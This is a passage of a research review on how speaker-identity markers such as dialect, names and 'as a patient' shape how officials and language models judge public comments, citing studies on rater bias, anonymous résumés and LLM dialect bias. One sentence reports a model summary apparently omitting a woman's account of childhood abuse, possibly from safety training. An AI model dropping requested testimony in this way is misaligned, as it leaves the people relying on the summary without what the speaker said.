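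In *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) used NICE's new value set to recalculate the estimates behind 39 past decisions. In almost all cases, the new set gave higher values to poor health, especially very poor health. For 11 decisions on non-cancer treatments that improve life without prolonging it, the estimated health gain fell by 37.5% on average, and the cost per QALY rose by 61.4%. For 17 cancer decisions, the estimated health gain rose by 12.5%.

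Both value sets came from the public, so these results don't measure a difference between patients and other people. But they illustrate the arithmetic in the table above, and patients' values could shift decisions in the same direction wherever they are higher than the public's. NICE assessed the change's effect on equality in *Modular update* (2026) and expects the change to disadvantage some disabled people disproportionately. It lists hearing loss among the conditions whose treatments might look less cost-effective. NICE defends the new set as a more accurate account of what people value, and plans to remind its committees that they can accept other evidence when the EQ-5D is poorly suited to a condition.

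*Patient and general public preferences for health states* argues that guidelines could require results based on both patients' and the public's values. Officials would then see when the choice of group changes the decision, instead of having one group's judgement built into the formula. A consultation that reports affected people's comments separately would let officials make a similar comparison.

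### Who finds a post offensive

To train software that detects offensive posts, companies have people rate examples. Developers have usually averaged the ratings, which treats disagreement as error. If a post insults a small minority, the average mostly reflects the ratings of people outside that minority.

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Nitesh Goyal and colleagues compared ratings of the same comments from three groups, which they called specialised rater pools: African American raters, LGBTQ raters and people who belonged to neither group. Raters' identity was a statistically significant predictor of their ratings on identity-related matters. Separate pools let developers see a minority's answers before averaging them with everyone else's, but they don't explain why those answers differ.

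Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, examined whether raters' beliefs help explain their judgements. They asked 641 Americans, 13% of them Black and 85% white, to rate five anti-Black posts, five posts in African American English and five posts containing swearing. The raters also answered questions about their attitudes, including a scale of racist beliefs that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

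Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, compared with 3.59 from white raters, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. The two groups' ratings of how racist the posts were did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Raters with more racist beliefs tended to find the posts less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, so these beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in offensiveness ratings, compared with about 1% for race.

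That correlation may be strong partly because the scale and the ratings of the posts measure the same attitude. One post complains that there is no white history month, and someone who shares that resentment will probably score high on the scale and see nothing wrong with the post. The study still shows that a rater's race doesn't predict their response well.

Sap and colleagues expected white raters to judge posts in African American English more harshly than Black raters would, but found no significant difference. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservative raters found the posts in this dialect more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. The researchers recommend including raters who speak the dialect or know that its features aren't inherently offensive, or preparing raters to recognise it. This means choosing raters for what they know about the dialect,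 without assuming that all Black raters know it.

In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein tried to recover the views of a minority outnumbered among raters. They trained a model to identify the group a post targets and predict how members of that group would rate it. Asking raters about their experiences online helped with the predictions and reduced the need to collect demographic details. Other researchers let a system's operator choose who sits on a simulated jury of raters. Both approaches predict people's opinions from their earlier answers, so they can't produce an objection that nobody has raised.

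### Variation within groups

The gaps between groups in these studies are small compared with the disagreements within each group. If both groups' ratings follow bell curves of equal width and their averages differ by d standard deviations, the chance that a random member of the higher-rating group gives a higher rating than a random member of the other group is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A chance of 50% would mean that group membership made no difference.

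| Comparison | Gap | Chance that the first person gives the higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| A patient and a nonpatient, all studies | 0.20 | 56% |
| A patient valuing their own health and a nonpatient | 0.67 | 68% |
| A Black rater and a white rater, anti-Black posts | 0.30 | 58% |

If we instead compare two raters by their racist beliefs, the one with the lower score finds the anti-Black posts more offensive about 67% of the time. All these percentages are approximate because real ratings don't follow bell curves exactly. But they show that a reader who treats one patient's rating as the typical patient's view, or one Black rater's as the typical Black view, will often be wrong.

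Small gaps are also hard to detect. An agency would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.20 standard deviations. With 40 comments from Deaf signers, it could easily notice a difference as large as 80% versus 5%, but would probably miss one the size of the average gap between patients and others. Finding no difference in a small consultation is therefore weak evidence that the groups agree.

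These comparisons measure how well identity predicts someone's opinion. Officials who read a comment already know the opinion and want to know whether the speaker's identity makes it more reliable. They can't learn this by comparing averages, because there is no independent record of how bad arthritis is or how offensive a post is. Cheng and colleagues similarly point out that researchers can't check value sets against an external standard. Two groups could even have the same average when one is better informed, if the other group's mistakes cancel out.

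The problem is smaller when the question is how the group reacts. If an agency wants to know whether most Deaf signers object to the term "hearing impaired", it can ask a good sample of them, whereas hearing people can at best predict the answer. The group as a whole can't be wrong about whether most of its members object, though any one signer's view may be unusual.

Researchers in these studies usually know which illness a participant has, but someone who writes "as a patient" in a consultation could be newly diagnosed, long recovered or lying. Patient samples may also omit the people with the most to report. Peeters and Stiggelbout mention a study of conditions worse than death in which most patients couldn't complete or understand the task. An agency could learn more about commenters who are patients by asking how long they have had the condition and how it affects an ordinary day, and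 by accepting answers from a carer when the patient can't reply.

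## Experiments on how people read comments with and without markers

To test how readers react to a marker such as "as a patient", an experimenter can give some people a comment with the marker and others the same comment without it. If the versions are assigned at random, any consistent difference in reactions comes from the marker. Surveys of patients and raters measure how far groups differ, but they can't show this effect.

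Few experiments change only what readers are told about the speaker's identity. Some also add instructions. Others change the comment itself, so that one group reads about an experience and the other reads a statistic. Researchers also measure different reactions. A reader may respect the speaker more, believe what the speaker reports, or change her own view of the policy, and she can do any of these without the others.

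### Telling raters whose dialect they are reading

In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". Someone who doesn't know this may find it crude or insulting. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) suspected that such misreadings had affected the labels on tweets used to train hate-speech detectors, because the labellers saw the text but nothing about its author. In one collection of about 25,000 tweets, those worded more like African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive", with a correlation of 0.42.

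That correlation doesn't show that the raters were wrong, or that knowing more about the author would have changed their minds. To test the second point, the researchers took 1,351 tweets and collected five ratings of each under three conditions, with different paid workers in each. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw which dialect an automatic system had assigned to it. A third saw the author's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. Workers answered yes, maybe or no to two questions: whether the tweet was offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. These are the results for tweets in African American English:

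| What workers saw | Workers | Could offend someone: yes | Could offend someone: maybe | Offends me: yes | Offends me: maybe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 110 | 42.5% | 25.1% | 26.9% | 12.5% |
| Tweet and dialect | 143 | 33.1% | 22.7% | 23.2% | 12.8% |
| Tweet and likely race | 81 | 30.1% | 28.4% | 18.0% | 15.0% |

Sap and colleagues scored a yes as 1, a maybe as 0.5 and a no as 0. The average score for whether a tweet could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both informed groups. The average score for whether it offended the worker fell from 0.33 to 0.25 in the race group, while the smaller fall in the dialect group wasn't statistically significant.

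Information about the author can correct a reading because the meaning of some words depends on who uses them. "Queer" is an insult from some people and a self-description from others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives a starker example, the invented message "don't tell your mum about our chats". It is alarming if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old and harmless if the child's older sibling sends it while planning a surprise present, but a reader can't tell which from the wording alone.

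The dialect of the tweets was already a marker, but many workers apparently didn't know how to interpret it. The two informed groups received a label and also instructions explaining that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, with the suffix "-ass" as an example. The race version also included worked examples. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing who wrote a tweet from the effect of the explanation. An agency that leaves dialect in its comments without explaining it to officials gives them only part of what the informed groups received.

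Rewriting the tweet in standard English would also have prevented the misreading, because readers don't take offence at "him". Where a dialect word only reveals the writer's background, a careful translation may protect the writer just as well as a note about dialect. But with a reclaimed word such as "queer", the editor must choose between leaving in what looks like a slur and removing the writer's own name for herself.

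Lower ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, since the ratings would also have fallen if the instructions had led workers to excuse genuine abuse. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that wanting not to seem prejudiced could have influenced their answers.

Knowing the author's background could also make a reader harsher. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) calls such information a "double-edged sword" because it can help a rater see that a seemingly offensive term is harmless, but can also trigger prejudice and lead the rater to label a minority's ordinary conversation as hateful. The paper doesn't test this, but a related finding makes it plausible. Sabadin and colleagues note that in *Annotators with Attitudes*, the later study of raters' beliefs, those with more racist beliefs were also more likely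 to rate African American English as toxic. The 2019 experiment didn't measure workers' prejudice, and an average rating can fall even if some workers rate more harshly.

### Experience as a reason

In *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (2021), Kubin, Puryear and colleagues asked 251 Americans what would make them respect an opinion they disagreed with on a moral issue. About 56% mentioned facts and statistics, and 21% mentioned personal experience.

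The researchers found that people respected political opponents more when the opponents based their views on experience rather than facts. In one experiment, 177 people read about individuals who disagreed with them on taxes, coal and guns. Some read that the opponent's view came from an experience, such as losing a job because of new coal regulations, and others read that it came from facts the opponent had learned. Average respect was 4.90 for opponents with an experience and 4.46 for those with facts. The result held when a research assistant posing as a passer-by discussed guns with 153 people in North Carolina. Coders rated those people's responses without knowing which approach the assistant had used. The result also held in a representative sample of 1,565 people who read real statistics or real experiences. Scheve, Zhang and Keil later replicated the finding in two experiments at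 Yale.

Readers didn't respond equally to every experience. Three of the experiments, all about guns, varied what the experience was and whose it was:

| People | Most respected basis for the view | Middle | Least respected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 273 | A relevant experience with guns (5.19) | Facts about guns (4.40) | An irrelevant misfortune, such as a bankruptcy (4.29) |
| 255 | An experience of harm or danger (5.34) | A harmless experience, such as a firearm safety course (4.55) | Facts (3.95) |
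| 408 | Suffering of their own (5.08) | A friend's or relative's suffering (4.66) | Suffering they had read about (4.21) |

The first and third rows are encouraging for anyone who wants officials to read testimony. People gave no extra respect for irrelevant experiences, and they gave more for first-hand experience than for second-hand stories. A careful reader would make the same distinctions when judging evidence. The second row is less reassuring, because a story isn't more informative just because it involves harm. Someone who has taken a safety course may know more about how people handle guns than someone whose family once faced an intruder.

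The size of the effect is uncertain. The paper's pooled estimate for respect is 1.86 standard deviations, but the gaps it reports in standard deviations for individual experiments are 0.38 and 0.54. These figures are hard to reconcile, and the smaller ones are safer to rely on. The effect was also weaker in less controlled material. In 137 transcripts of CNN and Fox News interviews with political opponents, hosts treated guests who relied on experience more than facts as slightly more rational, but there was no significant overall effect on respect.

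All these experiments changed the speaker's reason along with the text, so they test lived-experience testimony as a whole and can't show what "as a gun owner" adds by itself. In the one that specified the speaker's identity, 1,897 people read about a Black woman who disagreed with them about gun laws. Average respect for her was 5.40 when she described an experience, 5.05 when she gave facts and 4.70 when she gave no reason. Describing an experience had helped other speakers too. But nobody in the experiment read the same words from a white man, so the result can't show whether readers discounted what she wrote because of who she was. Kubin and colleagues also point out that they didn't specifically test accounts of racism or sexism, which have a long history of being disbelieved.

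### Respect, belief and changes of mind

Readers give a comment a better hearing when they respect the speaker, but its weight as evidence depends on whether they believe it and what they conclude from it. In another experiment, 1,412 people read about someone who disagreed with them on immigration. The opponent was an ordinary person with a relevant experience, an ordinary person with facts, or a scientist who had studied the policy's effects. On a scale where higher scores meant less doubt, the experience scored 4.77, the scientist's research 4.47 and the ordinary person's facts 3.75.

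The researchers found it striking that people regarded one anecdote as truer than scientific research. This is partly reasonable, because a claim about what happened to one person is much smaller, and so easier to believe, than a claim about a policy's effect on a whole country. But it would be a mistake to treat the story as proof of the larger claim. The experiment measured how much people doubted what the opponent said, so it doesn't show how many made that mistake.

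Kubin and colleagues deliberately did not study persuasion, but a more recent experiment measured it. Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, worked with an American school district that was redrawing its attendance zones. They used language models and human editors to turn 2,480 comments into 124 first-person stories, each combining several people's contributions. In the experiment, 198 parents from elsewhere in the United States each read four of these stories, two in favour of changing the zones and two against. The researchers randomly assigned each parent to read versions that emphasised experiences, opinions or a mixture, or to read lightly edited extracts from the original comments.

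On a five-point scale, parents rated the versions rich in experience an average of 3.72 for respect and 3.64 for trust, compared with 3.29 and 3.26 for the versions rich in opinion. The researchers had also predicted that parents would feel more connected to the speakers, understand them better and be more curious about them, but they report significant differences only for respect and trust. Parents' positions on school zones changed by similar amounts whichever version they read. However, each parent had read stories on both sides before being asked again, and the stories could have offset each other's effects, so this isn't strong evidence that experiences fail to persuade.

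Kessler, Dimitrakopoulou and Roy (2023), listed in the references of *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), made a similar comparison. They give the result in their title, *Hearing Personal Experiences Improves Social Evaluations Compared to Personal Opinions, Especially for Polarized Parties*. Social evaluations are judgements of the person, so the finding supports the result for respect and trust but does not extend it to belief in what the person claims.

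Interviews with 21 residents of the school district help to explain how people can respect a comment without agreeing with it. Every resident recognised something in the events of at least one story, but they reacted very differently to the conclusions. One critic of the rezoning accepted that the problems were real but replied that they "are not going to be fixed by redrawing". It is sensible to believe the testimony in a comment while rejecting its argument, as this critic did, but an official reading a summary can do so only if the summary keeps the events separate from the recommendation.

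Persuasion can also occur without any gain in respect. *Listening Builds Trust, But Stories Change Minds* reports on research by Porat, including an experiment in which attentive listening improved people's impression of someone trying to persuade them but didn't make that person's story more persuasive, so a good opinion of the speaker apparently wasn't what persuaded them.

Summaries could combine both kinds of reason. In *Reducing Political Dehumanization by Pairing Facts With Personal Experiences*, Kubin, Gray and von Sikorski report four studies in two countries. They found that journalists and social media users could increase tolerance of opponents by adding personal experiences to facts about guns or climate policy. An official's summary could likewise give the number of signers who object to "hearing impaired" and quote one who explains why.

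Knowing more about speakers may also help readers understand a range of views, whether or not they adopt any of them. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, had 44 university students draft policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers. All the students could see how much support a model predicted for each draft among 90 people the researchers had interviewed. One group could also open the interviewees' profiles and hear them explain their views in recordings of 60 to 90 seconds. Students in this group reported more perspective-taking, and their drafts acknowledged more viewpoints. But the other group saw only generic icons, without identities or reasons, so the benefit may have come entirely from the reasons. An agency considering masking would learn more from an experiment that gave both groups the reasons but only one group the identities.

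### Anonymous job applications

Employers have tested masking more directly than consultations have, by hiding applicants' names. In 2006 France passed a law requiring larger firms to use anonymous résumés, but the government delayed putting it into effect and later ran a trial. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports the results. The public employment service invited hiring firms to take part and randomly assigned those that agreed to receive either ordinary résumés or copies without the name, address and other personal details.

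The researchers counted applicants as belonging to a minority if they came from an immigrant background or lived in a deprived neighbourhood. With ordinary résumés, about one in ten of these applicants got an interview, compared with about one in eight of the others. Removing names from the résumés made this small gap much larger, with about one in 22 minority applicants getting an interview, compared with about one in six of the others.

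One explanation is that firms chose whether to take part, and those that already treated minority applicants well were more willing to join. Their recruiters may even have been making a special effort for minority applicants, which anonymity prevented. The trial therefore measured what happens when fairly well-disposed readers lose information, and provides little evidence about the firms that refused.

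The second explanation is that a recruiter may judge a long gap in employment less severely if the name or address on the résumé suggests that the applicant has faced discrimination or had fewer opportunities. Without those details, the recruiter sees the gap but not its likely explanation. The same could happen in a consultation. Written English is a second language for many Deaf people who sign. If an agency deletes "As a Deaf person who signs" from a comment but doesn't correct the grammar, an official may attribute the errors to carelessness.

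Anonymity has helped minority applicants elsewhere. Åslund and Skans (2012), in *Do Anonymous Job Application Procedures Level the Playing Field?*, studied a trial in Gothenburg, Sweden, where parts of the city administration hid applicants' names and sex at the first stage. Both women and people of non-Western origin became more likely to get an interview there, relative to the parts that kept the usual procedure. Women also received more job offers, but people of non-Western origin didn't. Interviewers can see who the applicant is, so a disadvantage that masking prevented at the first stage can return at the interview. The city didn't choose at random which parts would hide this information, so the study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the French trial.

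An Australian trial fits the first French explanation. In *Going Blind to See More Clearly* (2017), Hiscox and colleagues asked more than 2,000 public servants to shortlist fictional candidates for a senior post. The public servants slightly favoured women and ethnic minorities when they could see names, and hiding the names removed this advantage.

Hiding names seems to remove readers' bias, whether for or against minority commenters. This makes it hard to generalise from a pilot. If an agency tests masking on officials who volunteer, it may conclude that masking hurts minority commenters, even though it would improve how the officials who declined read comments.

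Résumés also differ from comments such as "We don't use that term", where the speaker's identity is part of the evidence. An applicant's origin matters mainly for interpreting the rest of the résumé, so even a trial in which anonymity clearly helped applicants wouldn't show how to treat such comments.

### When human readers use markers well

The dialect experiment suggests that readers do better when they know what a marker means. In the French trial, well-disposed recruiters probably used the name and address to interpret the rest of the résumé. Prejudice can interfere with such uses of markers, and so can a reader's own position. On the school district's website, stories were labeled as coming from parents, students or staff, and most of the visitors who took part were parents. The median trust rating was 5 for parents' stories, 3 for students' and 1 for staff members'. One interviewee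 discounted a story because it came from a student, who "may or may not be able to enunciate". The ratings were few and the stories differed in content, so the labels may not explain the gap, but it is what one would expect if people trust speakers who resemble them.

Markers can also affect how others judge the person reading a comment. *In a Polarized World, an Open Mind Can Hurt Your Reputation*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes research by Hussein and Wheeler on how people judge members of their own party who listen to an opposing view. People approved of listening when the view came from someone in their own party or someone whose party they didn't know, but they thought worse of the listener when the same view came from a member of the other party. An official who has to defend her reading to colleagues or politicians may therefore find it easier to engage with a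 comment whose author's party is unknown. This is a reason to mask party affiliation, which seldom adds evidence about the matter under discussion, but a weaker reason to hide that someone is Deaf or drives a truck.

The experiments support masking markers most clearly when readers are hostile to a group and can judge a comment from its content alone. They also support keeping markers when readers are well disposed toward the group, understand what the markers mean and need them to interpret something else in the comment. Many officials will fall between these two cases, and an agency cannot determine which description fits its staff from their assurances or from results with volunteers elsewhere.

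Before a consultation opens, an agency could test how speaker markers affect its officials' reading by randomly giving them versions of the same comments that differ only in the speaker. If officials wrongly doubt a Deaf signer's report that a feedback link is broken, but rightly give extra credence to her comment that "we don't use that term", the agency can hide markers for questions about whether something works and keep them for questions about a community's own terms.

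## Experiments on how language models treat markers

Researchers can test a language model on two versions of the same comment more easily than they can test a person. A person who read both versions would notice the repetition and might guess the purpose, so experimenters usually show each version to different people. A model can judge each version in a separate request, with no memory of the other, and repeat the task thousands of times.

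An agency that uses a model to process comments needs to know whether the model rates people lower for how they write or who they are, whether removing markers prevents this, and whether its output preserves testimony. Most of the relevant experiments involve other tasks, such as rating tweets, screening teachers and answering people in distress, so they are only indirect evidence about consultations.

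### The matched-guise method

The psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues introduced the matched-guise test in 1960. Each bilingual speaker recorded the same passage in two languages, and listeners, who thought they were hearing different people, judged each voice's character. Any consistent difference in the judgements came from the language.

In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted the test to language models. They inserted a text in African American English into a sentence of the form "A person who says … is", and measured how likely the model was to continue with various trait words. They then did the same with a text in standard American English. Suppose there are n pairs of texts, with aᵢ the dialect version and sᵢ the standard version of pair i. The model's association between the dialect and a trait x is

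q(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ log [P(x | aᵢ) / P(x | sᵢ)].

A positive score means the model links the trait more closely with the dialect. If a model gave "lazy" a probability of 2% after the dialect version and 1% after the standard one, that pair would contribute log 2, or about 0.69. The two texts had the same meaning in some tests but not in others, because people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things. Only the tests with matching meanings isolate the effect of dialect.

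The models associated African American English with negative traits such as "dirty" and "lazy", but produced comparatively positive stereotypes when told the speaker's race. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), this contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. That training had apparently led the models to describe Black people favorably without changing how they treated someone who wrote in the dialect.

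### Retests on newer models

The penalty for dialect has persisted in models newer than GPT-4. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He constructed 35 pairs of texts with the same content (15 self-introductions and 20 messages) and repeatedly asked the models yes-or-no questions about each text. The table shows how the average share of yes answers changed when African American English replaced standard English.

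| Question | Change in yes answers (percentage points) | Models that moved in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The result for professional tone is the largest but the easiest to explain. Many people use "professional" to mean standard English, so the models may be repeating a convention, although Törnberg points out that nothing in the dialect itself justifies it. The results for anger and toxicity matter more to an agency that uses a model to screen out abuse. If real comments behaved like Törnberg's messages, the model would flag about nine more of every hundred comments if they were written in dialect rather than standard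 English. The true figure could be quite different, because he used only 20 messages and created the dialect versions by applying features from a list, which can put more of those features into a sentence than people normally use.

In a separate experiment, Törnberg changed only the first name in short biographies. Replacing a white name with a Black one reduced yes answers about self-discipline by 6 points and increased yes answers about aggression by about 1 point. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable, by an average of 3 points. He suggests that developers have overcorrected the kind of bias that auditors can find most easily. The two experiments used different texts, so their results are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that deleting names while leaving the dialect unchanged would remove the weaker signal from the comments an agency receives.

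In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three models favoured standard English over African American English more when they saw both versions of a tweet together than when they rated each separately. The experiment used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard version written by a paid worker. The models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The increase was less consistent in other versions of Llama, one of the three models. This is a concern for consultations because a model that summarises comments in batches also reads dialect and standard English side by side.

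Telling the models which dialect they were reading increased the bias further. In the 2019 experiment on hate-speech labels, human raters became more lenient when they knew the dialect, but they were also told how to interpret it. Findings on explicit racial labels conflict too. The models in Hofmann's study described African Americans favourably when the prompt named their race, whereas every model in *Aligning to What?* (2025) associated them with unfavourable traits. An agency therefore can't assume that a model will respond to "as a Black woman" as it does to dialect, or that two models will respond alike.

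Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training a model to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard version. Equal scores make sense here because the two versions mean the same thing, whereas in the asymmetric pairs, changing an identity word should change the answer. The training reduced the bias on some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but not consistently when it compared them side by side.

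An agency could instead translate comments into standard English before a model scores them, leaving cues such as "as a carer" in place. If the translation is accurate, this should remove the penalty, since matched-guise tests measure the difference between the dialect and standard English versions. However, the translating model may not understand the dialect well. Kondapally and colleagues cite a benchmark on which models were less accurate with African American English than with standard English. One likely reason is that the dialect makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, according to figures cited in *Dialect vs Demographics*.

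Poor translation can also weaken the tests. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) applies the matched-guise method to housing decisions and adds two Nigerian varieties of English. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, and two native speakers checked them. The sentences therefore partly reflect how the model imitates Nigerian writing, which may differ from what a housing office would receive.

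### What redaction leaves behind

Removing a speaker's identity is harder than removing a name. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the résumés and video interview transcripts of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They asked it to recommend, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether to hire each person.

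They first compared how often each group reached a chosen cut-off score. If 40% of women and 50% of men passed, for example, the ratio of the two rates would be 0.8, the level at which American employment regulators start to be concerned. At the lowest cut-off, the model passed all groups at similar rates. At higher cut-offs, the differences were uncertain and inconsistent. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to receive a 5, but less likely to receive at least a 4.

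The researchers then removed names, titles, third-person pronouns and colleges, along with references to the applicant's race, spouse or children. The group ratios changed relatively little.

One possible reason is that GPT-3.5 could still infer applicants' race or gender. The researchers trained a separate statistical model to predict both from the redacted documents, and it did so quite accurately, though less accurately than with the originals. The remaining clues may have included jobs that are more common among women or a dialect associated with a particular group. This test doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 used such clues.

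There may also have been little bias for redaction to remove. Some groups may have been better qualified on average, in which case a fair model would have given them higher scores with or without names. To test for bias directly, the researchers created versions of each application that differed only in details such as the name and pronouns, and gave them to eight models. The models generally rated women and minority applicants moderately higher than men and white applicants with the same qualifications. Hiding those details from such a model would remove that advantage, much as anonymous résumés seem to have done in France.

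These models are old, and Gaebler and colleagues note that other studies found bias in the opposite direction. Their warning about audits applies more generally. When a system deletes names before scoring applicants, an auditor who swaps the names will find no effect, even if the system penalises the same people for their dialect. An agency that masks names in comments could get the same false reassurance from a name-swapping test.

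Redaction may work better on a short comment than on a résumé and an interview, because a single line contains fewer clues. But the audit's rule also removed mentions of an applicant being a mother or father, which is reasonable in hiring but would be a mistake when a hospital consults people about its cots.

### Summaries of life stories

A model can lose what a speaker said even when it doesn't give the speaker a lower score. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models to summarise 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans described the main chapters of their lives, and to list each person's core values. The interview sections averaged about 3,500 words.

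One experiment tested three models on each interview with and without an extra sentence giving the interviewee's race and gender. When the sentence identified the interviewee as a Black man, all three models became less likely to list values such as self-awareness or personal growth. One model listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women.

The summaries still differed in faithfulness when the sentence was left out. The models reused similar proportions of people's own words across the groups, but there were some differences on an automatic measure of how close the summaries were in meaning to the originals. With one model, the summaries of Black men's interviews were less close than those of any other group. With the other two, the summaries of white men's interviews were closer than those of some other groups. Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge that many of the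 differences were small and that some models may still be good enough to use.

Psychology researchers who read eight of the interviews in full found more serious problems. One Black interviewee described growing up with few positive experiences of white people, and a summary turned this into "hatred for white people". A man described doing well at school before family circumstances contributed to an addiction, but a summary said his whole life had revolved around addiction. On average, the readers found racial stereotypes in about a fifth of two models' summaries of Black interviewees, and in none of the summaries of white interviewees. These figures are very uncertain because each group had only four people.

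Some omissions had no obvious connection to race. Summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death. Another summary omitted the childhood sexual abuse that a woman had discussed at length, possibly because safety training had made the model avoid the subject. The models also tended to make people's stories more positive. An agency collecting testimony about harm would have reason to worry about both the omissions and the positive slant, even if they affected every group equally.

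Masking would prevent the changes caused by the extra sentence. It would not stop a summary from leaving out a death, and it could make a misreading like the one about "hatred" harder to catch if the person checking the summary couldn't tell who had spoken.

### Opinions that few people share

A model that summarizes a consultation also has to choose which people's views to include. To study rare views, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. It asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, then scored, from 0 to 1, how well summaries represented each opinion.

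People who thought they were in a minority scored lower with every model. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs but was only about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, by measuring how isolated each one was from similar opinions. The gaps for these averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the gap was at most 0.002, so comparing a small group with a large one does not by itself explain the other gaps.

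The opinions selected by the two methods overlapped by less than 10%. Someone who wrote that AI gave them a "judgement-free space" to talk about post-traumatic stress felt they were in a minority, although many others also mentioned using AI for support. Someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha made an unusual comment but didn't think their opinion was unusual.

Neither method identifies demographic groups, so the study can't show that models under-represent Deaf people or carers. But it does raise concern about lived-experience testimony. The software was designed to pick out people who reached a common position by an unusual route, including a personal story, and a summary could report their position accurately but leave out the story.

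The gaps are modest, and the scores come from a model built for the task. The researchers ranked five summarising models by that model's scores and by human ratings. The two rankings agreed less on how fully opinions were represented than on any other quality they measured, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

### Comments that models write themselves

In DOCKETBench, a test based on 558 American rulemakings, Spangher and colleagues gave models a proposed federal rule, asked for feedback, and compared the models' claims with those in real public comments. They didn't ask the models to summarise human comments, so the experiment doesn't measure how much testimony a summary loses.

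GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, argued very differently from the public:

| Type of claim | Human commenters | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Normative (about what is right or fair) | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Procedural | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Opposes the proposal | 30.4% | 5.1% |
| Recommends changing it | 43.8% | 85.9% |

The last two rows classify claims by the action requested, so they overlap with the first three. The low share of experiential claims isn't necessarily a fault in the model. It has never driven a truck or waited at a check-in kiosk, so if it wrote "I was stuck on an exit ramp for ten hours", it would be inventing evidence. But an agency that used model-written comments as a substitute for asking the public would learn a lot about procedure and very little about what happens to people under the rule.

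Asking a model to write as a particular kind of person didn't solve this. Prompting models to adopt seven roles, including labour unions and affected individuals, helped them cover more of the points that people had made, mostly because they wrote several times as many claims. The share of their claims that matched a human claim barely changed. Without roles, most of the models agreed least with labour unions. About three-quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims. Other human commenters also disagreed with unions relatively often, but the models did so more.

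The models imitated the style of public comments much better than their content. Between 65% and 82% of the models' writing styles and ways of framing an argument also appeared in human comments on the same rule, but only 18% to 30% of the models' claims did. An official therefore can't safely assume that a comment with a convincing tone says what an affected person would have said.

The human column also suggests a weakness in judging summaries by how many claims they cover. Fewer than 6% of the public's claims were experiential, so a summary could omit all of them and still cover more than 94% of the total.

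### Explaining people by their identity

Models can also give too much weight to a marker. In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026) took 50 questions sent to a counselling website. They gave ChatGPT each question unchanged, then with a statement that the writer was straight, and then with a statement that the writer was, for example, gay, bisexual or transgender. They ran every version three times and recorded whether a behaviour appeared in any of the three answers.

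ChatGPT mentioned the writer's identity for 39 of the 50 questions when the writer was LGBTQIA+, but for two when the writer was straight. It dwelt on identity more than the question required in nine cases when the writer was LGBTQIA+ and in none when the writer was straight. When a man who said he was gay asked why he could no longer laugh, ChatGPT suggested that gay men often use humour as a "social shield", though nothing in his question connected his sexuality to the problem. The practical advice was otherwise similar across the versions.

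Counting a behaviour if it appeared in any of three answers overstates how common it would be in a single conversation. The nine cases also rest on judgements about what a question required. Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on a larger scale in *CompAIssionate Other*. They added a sentence such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White" to posts by people in distress, many of whom had written about suicide, and compared the answers of six models.

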